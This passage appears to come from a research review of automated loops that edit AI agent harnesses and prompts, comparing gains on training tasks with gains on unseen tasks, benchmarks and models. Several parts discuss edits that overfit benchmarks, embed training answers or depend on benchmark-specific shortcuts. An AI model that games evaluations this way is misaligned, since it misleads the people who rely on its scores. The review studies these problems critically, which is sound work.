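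TextReg's first stage comes closest to showing this. Without its filter for case-specific feedback, accuracy fell on the harder puzzles for all four models, and from 88.8% to 85.8% on new three-object puzzles. But the filter also removes stylistic suggestions and favours recurring rules, so reduced memorisation may not explain all of the filter's benefit.

RRSI's critic is even harder to assess, because no ablation removes only the critic. In the coding search, it screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright, because of a mislabelled component rather than a copied answer. *BioMed Harness* (2026), a system for biomarker research that uses RRSI, gives its critic a more concrete list of things to look for, including task identifiers, embedded answers and branches that depend on the benchmark. A critic with such a list would probably still miss Meta-Harness's working method for legal tasks,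 which contains none of these.

Changing the training data may work better against such habits. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each training batch, so an edit that suits only one format is less useful. The paper presents this as a safeguard, but a comparison with single-benchmark batches of the same size would show its effect more clearly.

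### Whether shorter edits generalise better

There is only weak evidence that small patches are less likely to contain special cases. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after a step that removes unnecessary changes, and found no significant difference in how many held-out tests they passed. TrpAutoRepair makes only one edit per patch, and its median patch did no better than GenProg's.

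Prompts show a similar pattern. In the experiment that tracked prompt growth, REVOLVE's final prompts averaged 131 tokens and TextReg's 160, but TextReg scored 47.0% on seven-object puzzles and REVOLVE 43.9%. Penalising length improved TextGrad by only 2.3 points on average, a third of the difference between TextGrad and TextReg. A longer prompt that describes a procedure for every task can generalise better than a short one made up of narrow rules.

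RRSI's results don't show whether smaller edits help for whole harnesses. Removing its restrictions on proposals lowered scores by 1.7 points on the three other benchmarks, but that ablation removed the edit limit together with the history and the exploration rule.

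## Results on unseen tasks from the same benchmark

The simplest check for overfitting is to split one benchmark, run the loop on part of it, and score the finished workflow on the rest. This check is fairly easy to pass, because changes that suit the benchmark's format or grader still help on the unseen tasks. Even so, published results range from no gain to a gain of 15 percentage points.

Several loops from late 2026, including *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) and *Scale and Selection* (2026), keep their test tasks separate from the start. *Scale and Selection* tests its robot agents in 100 runs on only ten tasks, so keeping test tasks separate doesn't guarantee a precise result.

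### No average gain on 34 test tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports the most negative result. The researchers ran AHE on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. They used 45 tasks for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. The seed harness had only a shell tool. Over five rounds, the model that performed the tasks also diagnosed the failures and wrote the edits. They then tested the harness that scored best on the validation tasks.

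| Model | Seed harness, test (%) | Evolved harness, test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Each score averages two runs of 34 tasks, or 68 attempts, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one attempt. Ten rounds with Opus gave 63.0%, no better than five.

A test of this size can easily miss a modest gain. Under the earlier assumptions about noise between runs and tasks, the difference between two harnesses has a standard error of 5.1 points for one model. For the average of all three models, the standard error is 3 to 4 points, depending on how often the models succeed and fail on the same tasks. The 95% interval for the average gain therefore runs from about −7 to 7 points, which rules out a large improvement but not one of three or four points.

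The researchers attribute the flat result to severe overfitting, but the loop gained little even on the tasks used to evolve the harness, so it had little to lose on new ones. When they evolved and scored the harness on all 89 tasks, the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. That 2.1-point rise is within the noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's score with the seed harness differed by 2.5 points between two experiments (59.4% and 56.9%).

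The edits don't look much like shortcuts either. Typical ones were instructions for the agent to produce its output early, copy fragile files before changing them, or recheck the requirements before finishing. The paper's examples of memorised facts, such as the exact settings for counting tokens in one dataset, come from a different method that adapts the harness to a single task. The loop may simply have found few useful edits of any kind.

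The setup also made useful edits harder to find. AHE normally runs each task twice so its proposer can compare a pass with a failure, but here it ran each task once per round. A score from one run of ten validation tasks also has a standard error of about 15 points, too large to identify the best of five harnesses.

### Spending the same budget on repeated attempts

The researchers also checked whether the loop's runs would be better used to retry each task. They gave every method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks and access to the benchmark's tests, which are programs that check whether a task is solved. Parallel sampling runs the seed harness five times and submits an attempt that passes. Sequential refinement gives the agent a summary of its last attempt and the test result before it tries again. Harness evolution is the AHE loop, and harness scaling edits the harness separately for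 each task.

In the table, pass@5 is the share of tasks solved by at least one of five attempts. Pass@1 is meant to be the success rate of a single attempt, but for parallel sampling it is the score after using the tests to select a successful attempt.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the seed harness | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 |
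| Harness evolution | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Most of the gap between 69.7% and 82.0% comes from this selection. If one attempt passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a task has a 30% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 83%. Parallel sampling gets the full benefit of this increase because the tests identify the successful attempt, while the evolved harness has to succeed on a single try. To match parallel sampling, the loop would have to raise the single-attempt success rate by more than 14 points.

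The pass@5 scores are a fairer comparison, because a task then counts as solved for both methods if any attempt passed. Harness evolution trailed by only three points, and the whole deficit came from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% of the tasks with evolution and 74.1% with parallel sampling. With GPT-5.4, evolution was slightly ahead, at 89.3% to 87.1%.

Repeated attempts also did better than harness evolution when the agent had no tests and had to judge its own attempts. Parallel sampling averaged 72.3%, a single attempt with the seed harness 68.2%, and harness evolution 67.4%. GPT-5.4's score fell 5.6 points after evolution, so editing a harness without a reliable grader may do harm.

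Parallel sampling is the right comparison for a loop that reports scores on its own search tasks, as AHE and Meta-Harness did on Terminal-Bench. Someone who has the tests and only wants those 89 tasks solved is better off retrying them. But a company with a refund agent has no test for the right decision on a new request, and parallel sampling would need five attempts for every customer. A repair loop runs its search once, and if the resulting workflow generalises, it improves every later attempt.

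### Large gains from adapting to one game

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent must discover by playing. The score is based on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. Over 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could edit its memory, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2 with the same change.

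In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the size of the symbols it had to match. When it could edit only its memory, it had cleared one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished the game in 256 actions.

The agent had 12 hours for each of five longer games from EdgeBench, and the researchers recorded its best score on each. The average best score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, a relative gain of about 11% overall.

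The agent adapted to each game separately, and all these gains were measured on the game it had adapted to. The researchers didn't test the resulting harness on other games. The results therefore support editing the harness during a long task with detailed feedback, but they don't show that the edits produce a reusable workflow.

### Gains for whole harnesses

*HarnessCompass* tests AHE on many more unseen tasks. The search used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the test used the other 450. The search again started from a shell tool, and GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning turned off, both performed the tasks and wrote the edits. On the test, the seed scored 51.6% and AHE's harness scored 54.7% after 20 rounds. The paper's own method, also called HarnessCompass, reached 60.4% after five rounds.

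The percentages are consistent with one run per task, which would give each difference a standard error of about 1.8 points. AHE's gain of 3.1 points is therefore suggestive but could be chance, while the gain of 8.8 points is very unlikely to be. A test with 34 tasks would probably not have detected the 3.1-point gain.

HarnessCompass rejects edits that name a task, a test or a private function in the code under repair. It also asks the agent what made the harness hard to use, and edits instructions and code on separate tracks before merging them. With only the restrictions, the loop reached 58.4% on the test tasks after two rounds. Adding the agent's comments raised the training score from 62% to 66% but lowered the test score to 55.8%. Adding the separate tracks then raised the test score to 60.4%. The restrictions look useful, but the study doesn't include the same loop without them,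 and AHE, the closest comparison, differs in other ways.

*ModularRSI* (2026) reports similar gains after searching on 120 separate tasks related to each benchmark. Scores rose from 47.6% to 52.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 73.4% to 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified. By the same calculation, each gain is a little less than two standard errors. The results fit the mixed evidence from *Beneath the Surface*, where ten of the sixteen repaired agents improved on the test tasks.

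*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its loop used Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer to repair the harness of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. HarnessBank stores successful harnesses by the component they change and the failure they address, so the proposer can later combine fixes for different problems.

Each candidate first runs on a sample of the training tasks. It continues only if its new code actually runs and it beats its parent by at least 1.96 standard errors. The loop has no validation set, so it returns the harness with the best training score. Luo and colleagues then ran this harness three times on each test task. In the table, the test sizes for AppWorld and SWE-bench come from the paper, and the others are sizes that fit its percentages.

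| Benchmark | Test tasks | Training gain (points) | Test score (%) | Test gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 36 | 6.3 | 36.1 → 45.4 | 9.3 |
| LiveCode | 39 | 21.0 | 58.1 → 71.8 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 100 | 12.7 | 54.3 → 66.0 | 11.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | 65 | 16.1 | 16.9 → 30.8 | 13.9 |
| GDPval | 58 | 8.4 | 43.7 → 52.9 | 9.2 |
| AppWorld | 168 | 17.8 | 41.3 → 56.7 | 15.4 |
| SWE-bench | 26 | 13.9 | 47.4 → 52.6 | 5.1 |

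Six of the seven test gains are statistically significant, all except SWE-bench, which has only 26 tasks. The average gain was 13.7 points on the training tasks and 11.2 on the test tasks, so most of the gain carried over.

Much of this success came from fixing a few common defects. Qwen often used up its reasoning budget and returned an empty message, so the repaired harness turned reasoning off after this happened. On LiveCode, neither a token budget 16 times larger nor turning reasoning off for every turn produced the same gain. Another useful edit made the agent check its work before finishing. On five benchmarks, a single kind of failure accounted for 49% to 88% of the seed's failures, so one general fix could help on many unseen tasks.

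Luo and colleagues also compared HarnessBank with GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which lets an agent rewrite its own code. HarnessBank made a significant gain on four of the five benchmarks, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one and GEPA on none. But HarnessBank used Opus 4.8 to propose edits while the other two used Qwen, which may explain part of its advantage.

Removing the strict gate's requirement of 1.96 standard errors left the test score on Terminal-Bench unchanged, so the gate doesn't explain that result. Without the requirement, though, the loop stored two useless harnesses and ran until it hit its round limit. *Raven* (2026), from the same company, builds on HarnessBank and cites these experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

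### Gains from prompt edits

The most precise estimate of the gain from prompt edits comes from the deep-research agent of Lumer and colleagues. On 500 test tasks about new topics, its score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The score improved on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Two more complete searches gained 0.130 and 0.112.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. These examples seem not to have helped, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, about the same as on new topics. The helpful parts were general rules, such as making one claim per citation and checking that the cited page supports it. A prompt can therefore contain memorised examples and still generalise. Most of the gain was in citation quality. The score for correct answers rose only from 0.895 to 0.925 on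 a subset of 200 test tasks.

Such rules may emerge only when the feedback is detailed. Lumer and colleagues ran two searches in which GEPA received comments on each aspect of citation quality and two in which it received only an overall score. The score on 120 test tasks rose by an average of 0.075 with the comments and fell by 0.021 without them.

Lumer and colleagues also tested the winning prompt with the copied answers removed. This version kept 0.047 of the full prompt's 0.083 gain on 100 test tasks, although neither that part nor the remaining 0.036 was statistically significant on its own. They describe it as a hand-written recipe that a practitioner could produce without a search, but they derived it from the optimized prompt, so the test doesn't show that someone would have thought of the same rules without one.

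Mitra and Mahmud studied prompts for single questions in law, mathematics and other fields, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions. From the second round onwards, the optimizer also received the validation questions and answers, so they were partly training data.

Validation accuracy improved for 12 of the 17 prompts. Nine of these also improved on the test, and the other three each got one fewer question right. Two prompts, which gained 26.3 and 23.8 points on the test, accounted for more than half of the total test gain. The other 15 gained an average of 6.4 points on validation and 2.5 on the test. Each search ran only once, with 30 to 66 test questions, and some small net changes combined many gains and losses on individual questions. On 49 legal questions, one prompt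 changed the outcome of 17 and finished with one fewer correct.

### HarnessX has no test set

*HarnessX* states that it measures all gains on the tasks used for evolution and doesn't evaluate unseen tasks. Its average gain of 14.5 points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark is therefore a training result and, like the *Self-Harness* gains, doesn't count as a test result.

HarnessX also reports the best round instead of the last one. With GPT-5.4 on 55 SWE-bench tasks, the success rate rose from 45.5% to 63.6% in round three, then fell to 50.9% by round five. The reported gain is therefore about 18 points, compared with 5.4 after the last round. The agent had two attempts at each task throughout, so its success rates with a single attempt would be lower.

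### Variation between complete runs of a loop

Most of these studies ran each loop once. Testing the final workflow many times reduces the noise in its score, but a second search might have produced a different workflow. Ye and colleagues ran web agents repeatedly to compare two memory methods with an agent without memory on 12 groups of tasks.

The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. In one group of 48 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 10.4 points. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, but if the comparisons were independent, at least 17 increases would occur by chance about 3% of the time. They are not fully independent, because both methods share the same baseline.

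Task order made a larger difference. In WebArena's default order, which begins with easier tasks, the memory method ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which was not significant. In random orders, the success rate fell by 4.5 points. On ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from the model's randomness.

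An early result can affect later ones. In one case, when a map website failed to load, the agent estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest path on a sphere. Such estimates were occasionally correct, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula on later tasks.

These agents saved lessons without testing them first, so a repair loop with a gate might vary less. Lumer and colleagues ran three GEPA searches, and the test gains averaged 0.107 with a standard deviation of 0.026. All three gains were clearly positive, but a single search could have made the method look considerably better or worse.

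### Why the results differ

The table shows how much the studies differ in their data and starting points. Gains are in percentage points except for the deep-research agent, whose score runs from 0 to 1.

| Study | Training / validation / test tasks | Seed workflow | Agent's model | Seed test score | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* | 45 / 10 / 34 | Shell tool only | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2% | 0.0 |
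| *HarnessCompass*, using AHE | 50 / none / 450 | Shell tool only | GPT-5.4, extended reasoning off | 51.6% | 3.1 |
| *HarnessCompass*, own method | 50 / none / 450 | Shell tool only | GPT-5.4, extended reasoning off | 51.6% | 8.8 |
| Luo and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 | 53 / none / 36 | Basic harness | Qwen3.6-27B | 36.1% | 9.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, six other benchmarks | Varies / none / 26 to 168 | Basic harness | Qwen3.6-27B | 16.9% to 58.1% | 5.1 to 15.4 |
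| Lumer and colleagues | 24 / 24 / 500 | Two detailed prompts | GPT-5.4 | 0.702 | 0.079 |
| Mitra and Mahmud | 25–58 / 14–32 / 30–66 | Prompt in five sections | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 Mini | About 40% to 80% | 5.2 on average |
| *HarnessX* | All / none / none | Published prompts and tools | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-9B | No test | No test |

Chance could explain part of the conflict. The gains in the two Terminal-Bench tests were 0.0 and 9.3 points, but the difference between them has a standard error of more than five points. A true gain of about four points in both studies would fit both results reasonably well. Chance is much less likely to explain HarnessBank's significant gains on five other benchmarks.

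Those gains plausibly depended on how much room there was for a harness to help. Qwen often failed for the same reason, which code could fix. On Terminal-Bench, a shell tool may already be enough for most tasks that the stronger models can solve. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee improvement. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest score of the three models in the negative study and didn't improve.

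The proposer's strength may also matter. Luo and colleagues, Lumer and colleagues, and Mitra and Mahmud all used a stronger or newer model to write the edits, while each model in the negative study repaired its own harness. HarnessCompass gained 8.8 points with GPT-5.4 as both proposer and agent, so a stronger proposer isn't always necessary. None of these studies varied the proposer while keeping the agent, the tasks and the rest of the loop fixed.

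The effects of search effort and validation size are also mostly untested. The extra experiment with Opus doubled the number of rounds but still ran each task once per round. Repeating the AHE experiment with two runs per task, a larger validation set and several hundred test tasks would show whether the original setup missed a gain.

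## Results on other benchmarks and later tasks

Unseen tasks from the same benchmark usually have the same tools and grader as the tasks the loop used. On another benchmark, the tools, the grader, the mix of tasks and the reasons the agent fails can all change. A rule that helps an agent edit source code may not help it recover a database, and may make it worse at something it used to do well.

Earlier results on transfer are mixed. RRSI's harnesses improved results on five other benchmarks, but the repaired agents in *Beneath the Surface* mostly gained coverage on one new benchmark and lost a little on another.

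The margin for error also shrinks as agents get better. According to *TransHarness*, an edit raises the success rate on the new tasks only if

b < a(1 − p)/p

where p is the seed workflow's success rate on those tasks, a the share of its failures that the edit fixes, and b the share of its successes that the edit breaks. When the seed passes half the tasks, an edit helps as long as it fixes failures at a higher rate than it breaks successes. When the seed passes 90%, an edit that fixes 45% of the failures must break fewer than 5% of the successes. A gate can check for such losses on the benchmark it uses, but not on the next one.

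A small or negative change on a new benchmark is evidence against transfer only if its interval excludes useful gains.

### TransHarness: choosing when to intervene

*TransHarness* repairs a coding agent on one benchmark, then freezes the repaired agent and tests it on two others. The training set has 100 hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro, each run three times. They come from eleven code repositories, none of which appears in DeepSWE, one of the two test benchmarks. The tasks also differ in kind. Product features account for 59% of the training tasks but only 3% of DeepSWE, where two thirds of the tasks concern programming tools.

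The loop starts from tasks the agent passed in one run and failed in another. A language model compares the two runs and writes an edit with three parts: a place in the harness, a trigger and guidance. In one edit, the trigger is a cut-off tool result, and the guidance is to read the rest before deciding something is missing. The guidance directs the agent to evidence in the current task instead of prescribing a fix. In one draft, the guidance was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change.

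Two filters then decide which edits to keep, using only the training tasks. The first replays recorded runs of other tasks to see when an edit's trigger would fire. It rejects the edit if the trigger would fire almost everywhere, or more often on successful runs than on failed ones. In the second, a language model checks that the traces support the diagnosis, that the guidance doesn't reveal the original task's solution, and that the guidance requires a correction only when a failed check or an explicit requirement calls for one.

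The table gives the test results, with a separate repair for each combination of model and harness. The light harnesses are Mini-SWE on DeepSWE and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Light | 65.5 → 69.0 | 85.4 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Code | 55.8 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 89.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Light | 63.4 → 67.3 | 77.5 → 82.0 |
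| GLM-5.3 Flash | ZCode | 60.2 → 61.9 | 82.0 → 83.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Light | 73.2 → 76.4 | 84.3 → 86.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 70.8 → 75.2 | 89.9 → 95.5 |

None of the four DeepSeek gains is statistically significant alone. For example, the 95% interval for the rise from 73.2% to 76.4% runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points. But all twelve scores rose, which would happen about once in 4,000 times if the edits did nothing and the results were independent. So the method probably helps, by about 3.5 points on average.

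The same study also ran its own version of Meta-Harness with DeepSeek and Mini-SWE. The new harness gained 2.0 points on the training tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. It fixed 12.7% of all runs and broke 16.8%, although some of these changes would also occur if the unchanged harness were rerun. The loss on DeepSWE is too small to be sure of. If its uncertainty is similar to that of the DeepSeek gain above, the interval runs from about −10 to 2 points. The search also tested only one candidate, whereas Meta-Harness typically tries about 60. The versions of Self-Harness and RRSI in this comparison also had small budgets, and each gained 0.3 points.

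The ablations give better evidence that the wording of the guidance matters than that its timing does. Delivering the guidance at the first opportunity, without waiting for its trigger, lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.8 points, which could be noise. Replacing the guidance with a fixed correction lowered the score by 10.9 points, and a harness built without the reviewing model scored 9.1 points lower.

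### New tasks after the first repair

A deployed agent also faces new kinds of task over time, and its owner may want to repair it again. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) simulated this with 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL first had 200 runs each to repair the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 of the tasks. RELAI-VCL, a product of the researchers' employer, rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on the other ten tasks, before giving each method another 200 runs on all 22.

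The reported transfer score covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 that the loop had already used. Subtracting the first-phase passes from the total leaves the passes on the 10 new tasks. The table shows the number of passes over two runs of each task.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after phase one | Ten new tasks, before phase two | All 22 tasks, after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
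| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA overfitted in the first phase. Its score on the 22 tasks was 54.5%, below the seed's 56.8%, and its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, organised as lessons from named tasks. The prompt is stronger evidence than the scores, because GEPA's agent passed only three fewer runs than the seed on the new tasks, and a difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard error of about 16 points. The same noise applies to the gains of the other two methods.

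Meta-Harness did at least as well as RELAI-VCL on the new tasks alone. Its first-phase edit was a general fix for detecting when commands had finished and for handling malformed tool calls. In the second phase, its score on the 22 tasks fell from 68.2% to 59.1%, while RELAI-VCL's rose from 72.7% to 77.3%. These are training scores, because all 22 tasks guided the second-phase edits.

The researchers credit RELAI-VCL's lead to its rule against breaking solved tasks. That is plausible, but RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the agent than GEPA and used a different search method. Running RELAI-VCL without the rule would test the explanation.

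Longer sequences of edits can also stop helping. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) built streams of tasks from existing benchmarks in three domains and found that accumulating edits did not ensure lasting gains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes one possible safeguard. When a new benchmark arrives, the loop mixes 40 tasks from it with 20 older tasks that the agent had solved, so each round gives some evidence of what an edit breaks.

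### New languages and a new kind of work

Repaired harnesses work much better after some changes in the tasks than after others. In the VERSE experiments, Wang and colleagues repaired agents on Python tasks from SWE-rebench, a growing collection of software bugs. They then tested the harnesses on 107 newer tasks, mostly in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript. A Meta-Harness version had gained 5.2 points on unseen Python tasks but only 1.2 on the newer ones. With about 100 tasks in each test, that difference could be due to chance.

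The average gain across Meta-Harness, AHE, Self-Harness and HarnessX was close to zero even on Python, so there was little improvement to carry over. VERSE adds tools that let the proposer run a draft edit before submitting it, and lets it revise its own instructions and tools. With these additions, the average gain over the seed was about 3 points on Python and 6.5 on the newer tasks, so the repairs that worked on Python also helped in other languages.

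Moving from software repair to Terminal-Bench was harder. SWE-rebench runs tests on a code change, whereas Terminal-Bench's grader inspects the final state of a machine. Wang and colleagues moved ten harnesses across without further edits, and all ten scored below the terminal seed's 37.1%, with an average of 32.0%. The seed scored 36.3% when they tested it again, so a lucky first run doesn't explain the gap. This is the clearest evidence of harmful transfer among these studies, though all ten harnesses came from the same training tasks and the same small model.

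One more round of repair on terminal tasks brought the average back to 36.9%, about what a fresh start would have given. In the opposite direction, ten harnesses repaired on Terminal-Bench averaged 29.9% on SWE-rebench, against 28.7% for the seed, so the repairs did little harm but had no clear benefit.

A record of past edits may make it easier to continue after such a change. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) stored each edit with the problem it addressed, its rationale, and its predicted and measured effects. Without this record, a proposer that inherits a harness has to infer why each part is there. In one text-classification experiment, the inherited harness started at 72.9% on new datasets, below the seed's 75.7%. After ten more rounds, it reached 74.1% without the record and 77.9% with it, while a search restarted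 from the seed reached 75.9%.

Most of these comparisons used one search per condition, but Yu and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with ten independently repaired harnesses. Continuing with the record gave a higher final score in nine of the ten, by a statistically significant average of 2.4 points. The final scores in every comparison come from tasks not used in the search.

### Harnesses revised on five games

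Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has its own rules, so the games provide another test of transfer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, agents improved a great deal by adapting to each game as they played it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) instead tested whether revisions based on some games help on others.

A model first used general coding tools to write a complete harness for itself. It played five development games through the harness, read the traces and scores, and revised the code, then repeated this cycle once. Twenty other games served only as a test set. The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts at each. This produced 27 lines of development and 81 versions of the harness. Testing every version on all 25 games took 2,025 evaluations.

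After two revisions, the average score (out of 100) had risen by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 on the test games. The 95% interval for the test gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have helped on average by a useful amount or not at all. The study could reliably detect only average gains of about 6.5 points or more. Testing every version ten times would narrow the interval but cost about $145,000, and the experiment has already involved more than $18,000 of model use.

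The study shows that scores on the development games overstated the improvement. The gain on those games was 5.62 points larger than the gain on the test games, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Before any revision, scores on the two sets were nearly equal.

The average change is small, but some individual changes are large, in both directions. When Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the tests for three lines of development, one again showed a large gain (about 31 points) and another a large loss (about 17). A lack of room for improvement can't explain the mixed results, because harnesses developed with human guidance reach 100 on these games with some of the same models.

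The loop had no gate to reject bad revisions. The models could have kept an earlier version, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Choosing the version with the best development score would have raised the average test gain to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68) and kept the original harness in nine of the 27 cases. The researchers chose this rule after seeing the test results, so it still needs a fresh test. If the rule also works there, part of the problem was failing to reject bad revisions.

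### Moving a repaired workflow to another model

Companies often change models, and a harness repaired for one model contains fixes for that model's mistakes. Tests of whether such a harness helps other models usually keep the benchmark fixed, so shortcuts can transfer along with real improvements. In *HarnessNet* (2026), two small models failed most of the ALFWorld test tasks on their own, but passed 68.8% and 49.5% of them with a harness evolved on ALFWorld with a different model, Qwen3.5-9B. However, shortcuts like the ALFWorld location rules that Ding and colleagues found would help any model.

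A harness built for a weak model can help a stronger one. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a loop that used only a Qwen model raised that model's test success from 29.2% to 78.0%. With the same harness, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini also used some of the edits more consistently than Qwen did, following one recipe for calculations in 94% of its runs, compared with 31% for Qwen.

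Using a harness with a model it wasn't built for can also lower that model's success rate. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of security agents, a harness built for the 30-billion-parameter Muse-Glimmer lowered the success rate of the larger GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. A harness built for Gemma raised its success rate by 32.2 points.

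Results in the other direction, from stronger models to weaker ones, are also mixed. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested harnesses optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, using 300 tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark. Haiku scored 30.0% with the default harness, 35.6% with AutoSaddler's, 31.4% with GEPA's and 30.2% with Meta-Harness's. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, each difference from the default has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so AutoSaddler's gain is hard to attribute to luck. Meta-Harness's result rules out a gain of more than about three points on these tasks, so it is one of the few near-zero results precise enough to count as evidence against a useful transfer.

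Yu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash with harnesses repaired for Claude Opus 5.5, and it did worse than with its own seed harness in all four domains they tested. The losses ranged from 0.6 points in text classification to 5.5 in office work. Four losses out of four would occur one time in 16 if the harnesses made no difference, so this is only moderate evidence of harm. After ten more rounds of repair, the inherited harness finished above a fresh search in all four domains when the record of past edits was included, but below it in three of the four when the record was left out.

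*HarnessCompass* reports a smaller benefit from transfer between models of more similar strength. Its harness, evolved with GPT-5.4, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 test tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If each score comes from one run per task, as the GPT-5.4 scores seem to, this 3.4-point gain is slightly less than two standard errors. GPT-5.4 gained 8.8 points on the same tasks, though it had more failures to fix.

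The VERSE experiments suggest which edits still help when the model changes. Wang and colleagues moved ten software harnesses to two larger models, and the average effect was close to zero. The exception was a harness that raised Qwen3-Coder-480B from 13.9% to 21.0%. With the seed harness, this model made its changes through shell commands, and quoting errors often kept them from reaching the file. The transferred harness had an editing tool that avoided this problem. Edits that addressed behavior specific to the original model did not transfer. Similarly, a clearer error message from the refund tool would probably help most models used in the refund agent, but a reminder written because one model tends to skip a step might only distract another.

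A model must also be able to use the edits. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran repair loops separately for six models and scored each task before the loop could learn from it. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B, a mid-strength model, gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had fewer failures to fix. Qwen3-32B had many, but on SkillsBench, a benchmark built around written skills, it loaded a skill in 25% of its runs. When it loaded one, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

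Mid-strength models do not always gain the most, however. On SkillsBench itself, Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 points, less than Qwen3-32B or Opus. The reported gains are also somewhat too high, because Lin and colleagues report each model's best result from three proposers.

The same study varied the proposer while keeping the agent's model fixed. On each benchmark, the average gains with the best and worst of the seven proposers differed by at most 3.1 points. The smallest proposer, Qwen3.5-9B, had the highest average gain on SkillsBench. Most of these loops could edit only written skills, so a strong proposer may matter more when it has to rewrite code.

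A company that serves several models could repair one harness using failures from all of them. Yu and colleagues tried this on text classification with Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the shared harness, the models averaged 75.2% on unseen examples, compared with 73.3% with the seed harness. They also averaged 75.2% when each had its own repaired harness. When all three used a harness repaired for only one of them, the average fell below the seed's, to between 66.8% and 72.2%.
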